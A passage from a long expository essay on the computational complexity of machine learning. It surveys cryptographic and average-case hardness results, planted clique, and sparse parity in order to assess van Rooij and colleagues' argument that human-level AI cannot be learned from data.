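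A more modest target that Hirahara identifies, raising his factor from n^ε to 1.01n, would already be a breakthrough. It would rule out the imaginary world from the section on Guerzhoy's objection, in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on typical instances. For a page of text, the factor would rise from at most 14 to about 24,000. His current instances could not reach 1.01n, because Gaussian elimination already finds a program of about n bits for them.

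Theorists have obtained a much larger factor for a more restricted learner, one that must answer with a monotone circuit. Such a circuit is built from AND and OR operations without NOT, so switching an input on can never switch the output off. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning monotone formulas of size n takes time n^Ω(log n), even if the learner may answer with a monotone circuit of size up to n^((log n)^(1−α)), for any α above zero. With 1,000 inputs and α = ½, the learner could use about three billion operations to imitate a formula of size 1,000. The exponent in the running time grows at least in proportion to log n, so the time grows faster than any polynomial, though the bound is much smaller than 2ⁿ.

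Cavalar and colleagues' proof assumes that no algorithm, even one that uses random choices, can solve SAT puzzles with three variables per condition in substantially less than exponential time. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The result is a reason not to assume that extra size always makes learning easy, but it doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, which can use negative weights to express NOT. Cavalar and colleagues call their setting "semi-proper" and say that a proof for learners that may answer in any form is currently out of reach.

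The amount of room also affects which assumption a hardness result needs. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima studied learning when no rule fits the data perfectly. They proved that NP is hard on average if and only if the length of the best program is hard to estimate on average to within a factor of nearly ℓ, where ℓ measures the complexity of the data source. Hardness with that much room is therefore equivalent to an average-case assumption that nobody has derived from P ≠ NP.

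### What the limit K means for an engineer

Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory, which gives her a larger limit K′. They add that engineers who claim they can build human-level AI implicitly assume their approach works for larger and larger limits. The theorem applies to every limit, but the hard instances for K′ are distributions whose shortest adequate programs are nearly as large as K′. Human behaviour does not become more complicated when she buys memory, so each purchase moves her further from the cases the theorem shows to be hard.

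Suppose the shortest adequate program for human behaviour were a trillion bits long. With page-long situations and c equal to 1, the stronger form of the theorem would cover methods that return programs of up to about 14 trillion bits. It would not cover a method that returned a program of 100 trillion bits. An engineer using such a method might need about 100 times as much data as for a trillion-bit program, since the number of examples that guarantees accuracy grows in proportion to the program's length. She would also still need a fast way to find the program, but nothing in the theorem suggests that this is impossible.

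A defender could reply that the shortest adequate program might be larger than any memory engineers can buy. The engineers would then fail for lack of storage, and condition (e), which guarantees that some program within the limit is good enough, would be false. But the theorem concerns the difficulty of finding a program that does fit.

The paper only requires a program to do slightly better than random picking, which also makes it unlikely that the shortest such program is very long. A program that always prints "I don't know" would take up a few hundred bits. If a person might give that answer in even one situation in a hundred, the program beats randomly chosen long strings by a wide margin. Van Rooij and colleagues could set a higher standard, and the general problem would still be NP-hard, but nobody knows how long the shortest program for human behaviour would then be, or how its length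 would compare with the memory engineers have.

Showing that a learner with plenty of memory must fail would require target rules that no fast method can learn, whatever form the learned rule takes. Servedio notes that such hardness results rest on average-case assumptions, often cryptographic ones, rather than on P ≠ NP alone.

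## Functions that no kind of model can learn if cryptography is secure

Cryptographers try to design functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, because a cipher is useless if an eavesdropper can work it out from intercepted messages. If they have succeeded, no feasible learner can learn these functions, however large its model.

### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is a rule with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the rule quickly, but its outputs look like coin tosses to everyone else. Suppose an observer can submit any inputs and see a one-bit output for each. The outputs come either from the rule, with a randomly chosen key, or from a truly random function, which tosses a coin for each new input and repeats its answer for repeated inputs. The rule is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time observer can tell the two sources apart noticeably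 better than by guessing.

Valiant pointed out in his 1984 paper that such functions cannot be learned efficiently. Servedio sets out the argument, which is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a fast learner could predict a pseudorandom function with 99% accuracy. An observer facing an unknown source could then use the learner as follows:

1. Collect examples from the source and run the learner on them.
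2. Take 100 new inputs and compare the learner's predictions with the source's outputs.
3. If at least 75 predictions are right, answer "pseudorandom". Otherwise answer "random".

If the source is the pseudorandom function, about 99 of the 100 predictions will be right. If it is truly random, the examples contain no information about the coin tosses for new inputs, so each prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The chance that at least 75 are right is then below one in 200,000. The observer can therefore tell the sources apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. A learner that was right only 51% of the time would also let the observer tell them apart, but the observer would need about 92,000 new inputs instead of 100.

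The argument does not assume any particular form or size for the learner's model. In Hirahara's hard instances, a learner could avoid the difficulty by returning a longer program, but a longer program does not help here. A model with a trillion weights could memorise every example, but its outputs on new inputs would still be guesses. Listing the outputs for all 128-bit inputs would take about 10³⁸ entries.

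The obstacle to learning these functions is computation rather than data. If the key has 128 bits, about 9,300 examples are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a rule that is 99% accurate, by the bound in the first section. But trying every key at a billion keys a second would take about 10²² years.

Pseudorandom functions also avoid a weakness of the Ingenia Theorem, which shows only that each method fails on some distribution, possibly a different one for each method. Suppose engineers finish designing a thousand feasible learning methods, and someone then picks a key at random. All thousand methods will almost certainly fail to learn the function with that key. A method with the key built in would succeed, but the engineers didn't know the key when they designed their methods.

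Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. Theorists have shown how to build them from any one-way function, so assuming that they exist is no stronger than the assumption behind most of cryptography. Engineers treat standard ciphers such as AES as if they were pseudorandom.

### Kearns and Valiant's simpler rules

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant found much simpler rules that are also hard to learn. They started from public-key cryptography, in which Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages to her but keeps the decryption method secret.

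Servedio illustrates their idea with a version of the RSA cipher. Alice picks two large primes p and q, each of which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and publishes their product N. Bob encrypts a number x by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by N. Alice decrypts the result by raising it to the power d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3 and again taking the remainder. For example, if p = 5 and q = 11, then N is 55 and d is 27. Bob encrypts 2 as 8, and Alice recovers the 2 because 8²⁷ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 55.

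An eavesdropper, Eve, knows N but not p, q or d. She can make examples of correct decryption by choosing any x and cubing it modulo N. If a fast learner could learn Alice's decryption rule from such examples, Eve could read Alice's messages. So if nobody can feasibly find cube roots modulo N, no fast learner can learn decryption, whatever kind of model it produces.

Raising a number to a large power takes a fairly complicated circuit. Kearns and Valiant's second idea was to do most of this work beforehand and include the results in the input. Instead of y alone, the learner gets the remainders of y, y², y⁴, y⁸, y¹⁶ and so on. Eve can compute these without the secret, so they don't make her problem easier. The decryption rule then only has to multiply the right entries. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, Alice multiplies the entries for y¹⁶, y⁸, y² and y. For y = 8 these are 36, 16, 9 and 8, and their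 product leaves remainder 2, as it should. The secret is which entries to multiply, much as the secret of a parity function is which bits to count.

A polynomial-size Boolean formula, an expression built from "and", "or" and "not", can carry out this multiplication, so no fast learner can learn all such formulas. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) and for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A node in a threshold circuit switches on when enough of its inputs are on, so the circuit is a simple kind of neural network. Their method works if any one of three problems is hard on average: factoring certain products of two primes, inverting RSA, or telling squares from non-squares modulo N. The inputs are encrypted messages in a suitable encoding, and a fast program can generate them.

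Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed that threshold circuits with only five layers can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring is hard. Under that assumption, such circuits are unlearnable even from uniformly random inputs, and even if the learner can ask for the output on any input it chooses.

### Small neural networks

Later papers showed that even simpler rules are hard to learn, under other assumptions. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, studied the "A or B or C" rules from the first section, but with a growing number of parts. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, strengthened that result and extended it to small networks. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved hardness for networks with fewer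 layers. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) covers networks with a single hidden layer if the labels are slightly noisy. In the table, Gaussian inputs are lists of independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, and n is the number of inputs.

| Result | Assumption | Inputs | What no fast learner can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz | Refuting random SAT puzzles is hard | Arbitrary bit strings | "Or" rules whose number of parts grows faster than log n |
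| Daniely and Vardi | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Arbitrary bit strings | "Or" rules with any growing number of parts; networks with one hidden layer and any growing number of nodes |
| Daniely and Vardi | The same | Gaussian | Networks with three hidden layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Learning with Rounding is hard | Gaussian, exact labels | Networks with two hidden layers, to high accuracy |
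| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | Continuous Learning with Errors is hard | Gaussian, slightly noisy labels | Networks with one hidden layer, even to low accuracy |

In all these results, the learner may answer in any form that a fast program can evaluate. For the "or" rules, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that random guessing is "essentially optimal".

The assumption concerns SAT puzzles made by choosing conditions at random. A puzzle with enough random conditions almost certainly has no solution, but an algorithm that refutes such puzzles must never reject a solvable one. The assumption is that for any fixed power of the number of variables, refuting puzzles with that many conditions is hard if each condition mentions enough variables.

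A local pseudorandom generator starts from a secret string of n random bits. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed formula to the bits at k randomly chosen positions, which are public. Daniely and Vardi assume that for a suitable formula and a fixed k, no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish the output bits from coin tosses, even when their number is n², n³ or any other fixed power of n.

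The generator becomes a learning problem if the announced positions are the input and the output bit is the label. If the generator produced the labels, they fit an "or" rule with at most 2ᵏ parts, one for each pattern of k bits on which the formula gives 1. Each part checks whether the secret string has its pattern at the announced positions. Since 2ᵏ stays fixed as n grows, a learner that could handle a number of parts that grows with n, however slowly, would predict new labels well once n was large enough. It could not predict coin tosses, so its accuracy would distinguish the generator's outputs from random bits.

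The previous section's method comes close to the limit of what fast algorithms can do. It rewrites a three-part rule as a list of clauses. The same rewriting works for any fixed number of parts q, but the learner has to start with about (2n)^q clauses for n-bit inputs. For 100 bits and ten parts, that is about 10²³.

The lower bounds for networks of fixed size are weaker. Under a stronger assumption about a particular generator, Daniely and Vardi show that learning a network with k hidden nodes takes time at least proportional to n^(k/21). For 42 nodes that is only n². Chen and colleagues also cite an algorithm that learns certain networks of any depth in time polynomial in the number of inputs, once the network's size and the permitted error are fixed. This is the fixed-parameter tractability that van Rooij's primer describes. It does not apply to the hard networks in Chen and colleagues'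 proof, because those networks grow with the number of inputs.

That proof assumes that a problem called Learning with Rounding is hard. The solver sees random lists of whole numbers and, for each list, a weighted sum with secret weights, reduced modulo some number and then rounded. Rounding hampers Gaussian elimination much as noise does for parity. Cryptographers have proposed ciphers based on this problem and its relatives because they expect these ciphers to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA.

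Chen and colleagues then convert bit strings into Gaussian numbers. For 101, for example, they draw three numbers from a bell curve and set each sign to positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, perhaps giving 0.7, −1.2 and 0.3. If the bits are random, the resulting numbers are exactly Gaussian. A small network can recover the bits from the signs unless a number is very close to zero, and the construction makes the network's output negligible in those cases. A fast learner for such networks could therefore be used to solve the original problem on bit strings quickly.

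These results partly answer the complaint that hardness proofs depend on contrived data, since Gaussian inputs with exact labels are about as simple as data can be. But the target networks are still contrived, because their weights encode a cryptographic problem. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020), an earlier paper by Daniely and Vardi, shows that most networks with ordinary weights, such as weights drawn from a bell curve, are also hard to learn, but it assumes that the learner must handle any input distribution. A human brain's weights are neither random nor chosen to encode a cryptographic problem, so neither result implies that a brain's behaviour is hard to learn.

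The assumptions also vary in how trustworthy they are. An earlier paper by Daniely, Nati Linial and Shalev-Shwartz relied on a broad conjecture about random puzzles. About a year later, Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer disproved it with an efficient algorithm. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, calls the conjecture "rather speculative" and describes how he and Shalev-Shwartz replaced it with the one about random SAT. The evidence for the newer conjecture is that decades of attempts to refute such puzzles efficiently have failed.

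### Why these proofs start from cryptography

The results would be more convincing if they assumed only P ≠ NP. The obstacle that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found, mentioned in the previous section, makes such a proof unlikely for learners that may output any kind of model.

The three-colouring reduction in the first section helps to explain why. It fails for learners that may answer in any form, because they can fit its examples whether or not the puzzle has a valid colouring. A reduction for such learners would have to turn every puzzle without a solution into examples that no fast program of any kind could predict. Producing unpredictable examples cheaply is what pseudorandom functions do, so the reduction would come close to building cryptography out of worst-case hardness, which nobody knows how to do. (Limiting the number of examples changes the picture, and theorists obtained an NP-hardness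 result for that setting in 2025.)

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) proved a converse in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, showing that if one-way functions do not exist, a very general kind of learning is feasible on average. In one version of the task, Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages. Eve watches the messages and then has to imitate Bob's next one so well that Alice could not tell the difference. Bob may change his internal state during the conversation, as long as a fast program could do what he does.

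Without one-way functions, a single fast method would let Eve succeed for typical secrets, and the number of messages she had to watch would grow only in proportion to the secret's length. If van Rooij is right that human thinking is tractable, a person could play Bob's part. So anyone who claims that even typical people are infeasible to imitate, however large the model, must assume both that one-way functions exist and that human behaviour uses something like them. Most cryptographers believe the first assumption, but the second is a separate claim about people.

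Hirahara and Nanashima measured how close the two kinds of hardness are in their 2026 paper on Pessiland, the hypothetical world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. Their result for NP, described in the previous section, concerns estimating the length of the best program to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ, the complexity of the data source.

Hirahara and Nanashima show that one-way functions exist if and only if the task stays hard on average at a factor of some constant times ℓ. If it does, it also stays hard at much larger factors, up to some fixed power of n. Closing the small gap between the two factors would rule out Pessiland. They think the narrow gap suggests that Pessiland is very unlikely to exist, but they say that closing it will take new ideas because their method probably cannot be pushed further.

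### Ciphers that people work out by hand

People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, so records of human behaviour could contain outputs that no feasible learner can predict. Whether this supports the intractability argument depends partly on where the key is.

Suppose the recorded situation includes the message but not the key. Nobody without the key can predict the encrypted text, so a machine that cannot predict it is no worse off than other people. AI-by-Learning requires only a behaviour that people might display in the situation, and people with different keys would write different things. AES encrypts blocks of 128 bits, and there are so many 256-bit keys that practically every possible block is the right answer for at least one of them. A program that wrote down a random block would therefore meet the definition.

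If the key is instead written at the top of the page, the learner needs only the AES procedure, which is public. It would probably never work out the procedure from keys, messages and encrypted texts alone, but neither would a person. People learn AES by reading the instructions, which are also available to a machine that learns from textbooks and code.

Guerzhoy suggests that the data might include code or intermediate steps. For ciphers, code doesn't help if the key stays secret, because cryptographers already assume that an attacker knows the procedure. The intermediate steps, however, reveal the key almost immediately. AES with a 128-bit key begins by adding the key to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so anyone who sees the message and the result of this first step can subtract one from the other to get the key.

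Hash functions, which Guerzhoy also mentions, usually have no key. They turn any text into a short string. A learner that has the function's code can compute the string just as a person can, but neither can feasibly find a text that produces a given string.

### Imitating a cipher

The outputs of a pseudorandom function are easy to fake, because no observer without the key can tell them from random ones using a feasible amount of computation. A program could answer each new message with random letters and repeat its earlier answer whenever a message recurred. To an observer without the key, the program would look just like a person using a cipher. Someone with the key would detect the program, but would detect a human impostor in the same way.

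Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves a related result about models that assign probabilities to strings, as language models do. Consider a generator that stretches a random 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits that look random. Someone with unlimited time could find the seed for any output and so describe that output in about 128 bits. But Fortnow shows that if a fast model fits the outputs at least as well as uniform guessing does, it must be almost identical to uniform guessing. This holds even for the best possible weights, however they are found.

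He concludes that machine learning copes with complex data partly because models don't need to be completely accurate and can treat whatever they cannot work out as random. For example, a model trained on web pages that contain some encrypted strings can spread its probabilities evenly over the possible characters in those strings and still predict the rest of the text well.

The intractability argument would have more support if all people were born with a shared secret that machines lacked. People could then predict one another easily, so the everyday evidence that they do would not count against the argument. The human genome holds about six billion bits, which is ample room for a 128-bit key, and nobody has proved that the mind contains no such key. But behaviour that depended on the key throughout would look very different from what we observe. Changing one bit of the input to a good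 cipher changes the output completely, whereas a spelling mistake in a question usually doesn't change the answer.

Some small part of human behaviour could still be pseudorandom, such as which of two equally suitable words a person chooses. A system that chose between them at random would mispredict some of the person's choices but would still behave as people do.

### How much a system could miss

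As explained in the section on Guerzhoy's objection, a little unlearnable behaviour cannot make AI-by-Learning hard, because a program has to meet the required standard only on average. Encryption by hand would be a very small part of human behaviour. Someone who did it for one hour a year would spend less than 0.02% of their waking hours on it.

An average over all situations can hide failures that matter, so a defender of the intractability argument could reasonably ask for more than good average performance. For example, people spend very little of their lives finding new proofs, but a system that could never find one would not be human-level. To use cryptography to show that AI cannot learn such an activity, someone would have to show that it involves a function that people can compute or learn but that no fast method could learn from the same evidence, including worked steps and instructions.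 Ciphers are not an example, because people learn them from instructions and keys and cannot learn them from their outputs.

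## Problems where the data suffice but the computation may not

Functions built from cryptography remain infeasible to learn however many examples a learner collects. Other learning problems are hard only over a range of data sizes or signal strengths, called a statistical–computational gap, where the data determine the answer but no known fast method finds it. Developers with enough resources can sometimes get past such a gap, so it matters how much they need.

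### A clique hidden in a random network

In the planted clique problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes in a network of, say, 10,000 is linked. Someone then picks k nodes at random and adds every missing link among them, which makes them a clique, a group of nodes that are all linked to one another. The problem is to find that clique.

Random networks contain cliques even when none is planted. According to Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, the largest clique in a random network of n nodes has about 2 log₂ n nodes. For 10,000 nodes the formula gives about 27, but it is an approximation for large n, and the largest accidental clique at that size has about 21. A planted clique slightly larger than the formula's value, such as one of 28 nodes, would be the largest in the network, so an exhaustive search would find it. But the time for an exhaustive search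 grows faster than any polynomial in n.

Fast methods look for side effects of the clique instead. The simplest method counts each node's links. An ordinary node has about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50, and belonging to a clique of k nodes adds about k/2 more. A clique of 500 gives its members about 250 extra links, or five standard deviations. A clique of 100 gives them only about 50 extra, and more than 1,500 other nodes have at least that many extra by chance. √n appears often in results about this problem because the standard deviation is about √n/2, and the clique's effect of about k/2 has to be compared with it.

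Better methods pool weak evidence from many nodes. Spectral methods analyse the whole table of links at once and can detect a clique of about √n nodes, or 100 here. Message passing repeatedly updates an estimate of whether each node belongs to the clique, using its neighbours' estimates, and works down to about 0.61√n. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives an algorithm that works down to 0.332√n in time about n^2.37. It adds up scores for small patterns of links, and a clique shifts the total away from zero.

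| Nodes | Largest accidental clique (2 log₂ n) | Spectral detection (√n) | Kunisky and Mao (0.332√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 100 | 33 |
| 1 million | 40 | 1,000 | 332 |
| 1 trillion | 80 | 1 million | 332,000 |

The constants in the last two columns hold only as n grows, so the first row does not show that the gap is almost closed. Kunisky and Mao's proof uses patterns of at most log n/(5 log log n) nodes, which is less than one node when n is 10,000. The gap is a difference between growth rates, so it is visible only in large networks.

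Smaller cliques can still be found, but finding them takes more computation. Suppose the clique has 50 nodes out of 10,000. An algorithm can pick two nodes at random and keep only the nodes linked to both, which leaves about 2,500. If both picked nodes belong to the clique, its other 48 members all remain, and 48 is close to √2,500. A random pair lies inside the clique about once in 40,000 draws, so the algorithm runs a fast method on about 40,000 small networks instead of one large one. In general, halving the size of the clique multiplies the time by about n, the number of nodes in the network.

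This is feasible in a network of 10,000 nodes. To find a clique of 28, a search can draw four nodes at a time. About one draw in 20 billion lands entirely inside the clique, but only one in 64 consists of four nodes that are all linked to one another, and the search can discard the rest immediately. That leaves about 320 million draws, each with a network of about 650 nodes linked to all four. When the four are in the clique, message passing should be able to find the other 24 members in that network, if its threshold holds at that size. At a million steps per network and a billion steps a second, the search takes nearly four days. In a network of a trillion nodes, reducing the size of clique that can be found from a million to 80 takes more than 13 halvings, each of which multiplies the time by a trillion.

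Nobody has proved that cliques much smaller than √n are hard to find. A proof would imply P ≠ NP, because if P = NP a fast method could find the largest clique. The evidence for hardness is decades of failed attempts and proofs that broad families of algorithms fail. Wein's survey covers one such family, low-degree polynomials, which combine only a few links at a time (counting triangles, for example, has degree three). These algorithms provably fail when the clique is much smaller than √n, and they capture most of the best known techniques for problems of this kind, but Wein warns against overconfidence in conjectures based on them.

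### Three relevant bits, or ten

Parity also has a gap between data and computation when the learner knows that only k of the n bits matter, a problem called sparse parity. The numbers below are for 1,000 bits.

| Relevant bits | Candidate sets | Clean examples that identify the rule (99% confidence) | Time to try every set at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 34 | 0.2 seconds |
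| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 85 | 8 million years |

If the labels are clean, more data removes the difficulty. With about 1,010 examples, Gaussian elimination finds the rule in roughly a billion steps, or one second, whether the rule involves three bits or ten. With 85 examples, there are too few equations to determine the rule, so the learner has to search the possible solutions for the one that uses only ten bits.

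If some labels are wrong, elimination fails and the learner has to search. Researchers believe that the time then grows as n^(ck) for some constant c (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023, *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*). Better search methods may lower c, but k stays in the exponent. For any fixed k the time is polynomial in n, so the problem is formally tractable, even though n¹⁰ is 10³⁰ when n is 1,000.

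### Learning from averages alone

The belief about noisy labels is unproven, but sparse parity has been proved hard for the statistical-query learners that Kearns studied. With each query, such a learner can ask only for the average, over the whole distribution, of some function of the input and label that takes values between −1 and 1. The answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. A typical query is how often bit 7 agrees with the label.

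Such questions reveal very little about a parity. If the rule is the parity of bits 2, 5 and 9, the parity of any other set of bits, such as bit 2 alone or bits 2 and 5, agrees with the label exactly half the time. More complicated questions do not help much either. The squares of a question's correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with a given question. If the true rule is any other parity, an answer that ignores the labels is still within the allowed error.

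With a tolerance of 0.01, each question can test at most about 10,000 candidates. The learner then needs about 17,000 questions to find three relevant bits out of 1,000, and 2.6 × 10¹⁹ to find ten. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states that, for k relevant bits out of n, T questions with tolerance τ are enough only if T/τ² is at least proportional to n^k.

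This result bounds only the number of questions and allows the learner unlimited computation between them, so it needs no unproven assumption and would hold even if P = NP. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* cites a proof of a similar bound for a version of planted clique in which the nodes are split into two groups and links run only between the groups. In that version, a statistical-query learner needs a number of questions that grows faster than any polynomial.

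Gradient descent is close to being a learner of this kind. At each step it computes an average over a batch of examples for every weight, which amounts to one question per weight. An average over m examples is accurate to about 1/√m. Edelman and colleagues use this to derive a limit on training. Ignoring logarithmic factors, for at least one of the candidate rules, the chance that training picks up any information about the rule is at most

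> 2 × (weights × steps × examples) / (number of candidate sets).

If ten of 1,000 bits are relevant, a model with a million weights, trained for a million steps on a million examples, has less than a one in 100,000 chance of success. With a trillion weights, a trillion examples and a million steps, the bound no longer rules out success. With the same resources but 15 relevant bits, the chance is at most about 0.3%. Around that size, each further relevant bit multiplies the number of candidates by 50 to 60, so a billion times more resources would make up for about five more bits.

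The limit does not cover every use of gradient descent. It allows the errors in the averages to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas real sampling errors are random. Very precise gradients from small batches can also contain information about individual examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if its gradients are accurate enough and the network has a very particular design. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether ordinary networks do much better than the limit suggests.

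### Networks that learn sparse parities

Barak and colleagues trained networks on random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. They used 15 designs, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden nodes, and fresh batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, they found a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

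The number of training steps grew roughly as n, the total number of bits, raised to a power proportional to k, the number of relevant bits. This is close to the statistical-query limit. Training took much less time when k was small, although nothing in the networks' design favoured rules with few relevant bits. But the problems were small, with only 27,405 candidates for four relevant bits out of 30, and the exponent got worse when n increased under the same training method.

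For most of a typical run the error stayed near 50%, and then it fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant bits grew gradually while the error stayed flat. Averaged over enough examples, the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and the difference accumulates. If the network had been guessing at random, some runs would have succeeded early, but none did in a million trials. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence that a network will never learn a task.

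Networks also use far more examples than the problem requires in principle. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) analyses a form of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each adjustment, and proves that it needs about n^(k−1) examples when k of the n bits are relevant. With three relevant bits out of 1,000, it needs about a million examples, although 34 would be enough to identify the rule.

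A larger network can make up for a smaller data set. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks of various widths on data sets of various sizes, 50 times for each combination, and found that wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. In their theoretical analysis, each hidden node starts with non-zero weights on only s inputs, where s is less than k, and the network needs about (n/k)^s hidden nodes and (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. With k = 10 relevant bits out of n = 1,000, the network needs about 100 million nodes and 10 billion examples if s = 4, but a trillion nodes and only a million examples if s = 6. The extra nodes amount to a parallel search, because having more of them makes it more likely that one starts with its weights mostly on the relevant bits.

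### A gap that follows from worst-case hardness

The gaps described so far either apply only to a restricted kind of learner or depend on unproven assumptions about average-case hardness. In 2025 Blanc and colleagues proved that such a gap exists for all learners if RP ≠ NP. This is nearly the weakest assumption available, and it is equivalent to the conjecture about randomised algorithms behind the Ingenia Theorem.

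Their result uses the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the standard measure of how many examples a class of rules requires. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "x is at least t", for some threshold t, can label a single number either way, but given two numbers they can never label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. This class therefore has VC dimension 1. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples a learner needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

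Blanc and colleagues showed that, unless RP = NP, there is a class that no method can learn in polynomial time from a number of examples bounded by any function of its VC dimension. The class has one rule for each SAT puzzle. An input is a puzzle and a position. If the puzzle is the rule's own, the label is the bit at that position in an encoded copy of the puzzle's first solution. Otherwise the label is 0. The encoding is redundant enough that most of its bits determine the whole solution.

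The VC dimension is 1, because any example labelled 1 reveals the puzzle, which determines the whole rule. From one such example, a learner with unlimited time can solve the puzzle and predict every label. A fast learner can instead collect enough examples to recover most of the encoded solution, and the number it needs is proportional to the length of the puzzle.

A method that learned these rules quickly from 20 examples could also be used to solve SAT quickly. To solve a new puzzle, one could write down 20 inputs that contain it and run the method on each of the roughly one million ways to label them. One of the labellings is correct, and the rule learned from it reveals the solution, which is easy to check. The same argument works for any fixed number of examples, and for a number that grows like log n, though it becomes impractical at 1,000 examples, which have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings.

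Because the theorem limits the learner's data instead of the kind of model it may return, it avoids the obstacle that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found for learners that may return any kind of model. But the theorem matters little to an engineer with plenty of data, because the class is easy to learn from enough examples. It shows only that learning from very few examples can be slow. It also concerns rules invented for the proof, and gives no reason to think that any natural task resembles them.

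Under the stronger assumption that SAT takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms, a learner with a small fraction of n examples needs exponential time, while one with only a constant factor more examples finishes in time proportional to n.

### What a gap would mean for scaling

In planted clique and sparse parity, the obstacle is that harder targets require more resources, and a builder can meet that requirement with more than one kind of resource. Edelman and colleagues connect this to the observation that large models improve predictably as developers add data and computation. In their parity problem, success depends on the product of the two, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

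If an important human ability had such a gap between the data and the computation needed to learn it, adding resources would help less than the trend on easier tasks suggested. As with parity, a thousandfold increase might let a network handle only one or two more relevant factors. Progress would also be hard to forecast, since a network might show no improvement for most of its training and then master the task. Neither outcome would make human-level AI impossible, but both could delay it, and the length of the delay would depend on quantities that are unknown for human abilities.

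To show that language has a gap of this kind, researchers would need to know roughly how many examples determine the ability in principle, and have evidence that fast methods need many more. None of these results provides either for language or any other human ability. Barak and colleagues leave open how far language and programming tasks contain parity-like searches. The closest evidence comes from Edelman and colleagues, who tried their wide, sparsely connected networks on 16 classification tasks that used ordinary data tables. The changes that helped with parity also helped there, and the networks sometimes beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Some real data may therefore pose a similar search problem, but a mild one, because random forests are also a fast method.

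Some human behaviour may take too much computation to learn even when there is enough data. When people's mental steps leave no trace in the data, a learner might have to discover the whole chain of steps at once, as with parity.

Partial knowledge is worthless in parity problems but usually valuable elsewhere. Someone who knows only the previous word of a sentence can guess the next one far better than chance. People can also hold only a handful of things in mind at once, which limits how many factors they can combine in a single step of deliberate, silent thought. If a decision depended jointly on four features out of 1,000, there would be about 41 billion possible sets of four, which an ordinary computer checking a billion a second could go through in under a minute. Unconscious processes such as recognising a face may combine many more features, but partial information helps there too,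 since people recognise faces they can only half see.

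## Whether language models refute the claim

Language models learn from records of what people wrote, so training one resembles Dr. Ingenia's task. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that such systems will fail to meet even the theorem's low bar and will behave differently from people under rigorous tests. They also predict that the systems' performance "cannot scale up", and they think the growing shortage of good training data already fits the theorem. Many people in machine learning reply that steady gains show the task is learnable.

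### The low bar, applied to text

To meet the theorem's standard, a program only has to do something a person might do slightly more often than random picking would. Suppose the situation is a question and the behaviour is a reply of 100 characters. At eight bits a character there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible replies, nearly all of them gibberish, so random picking practically never succeeds. A chatbot meets the standard if one reply in a hundred is something a person might have written. Current chatbots do far better than that. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

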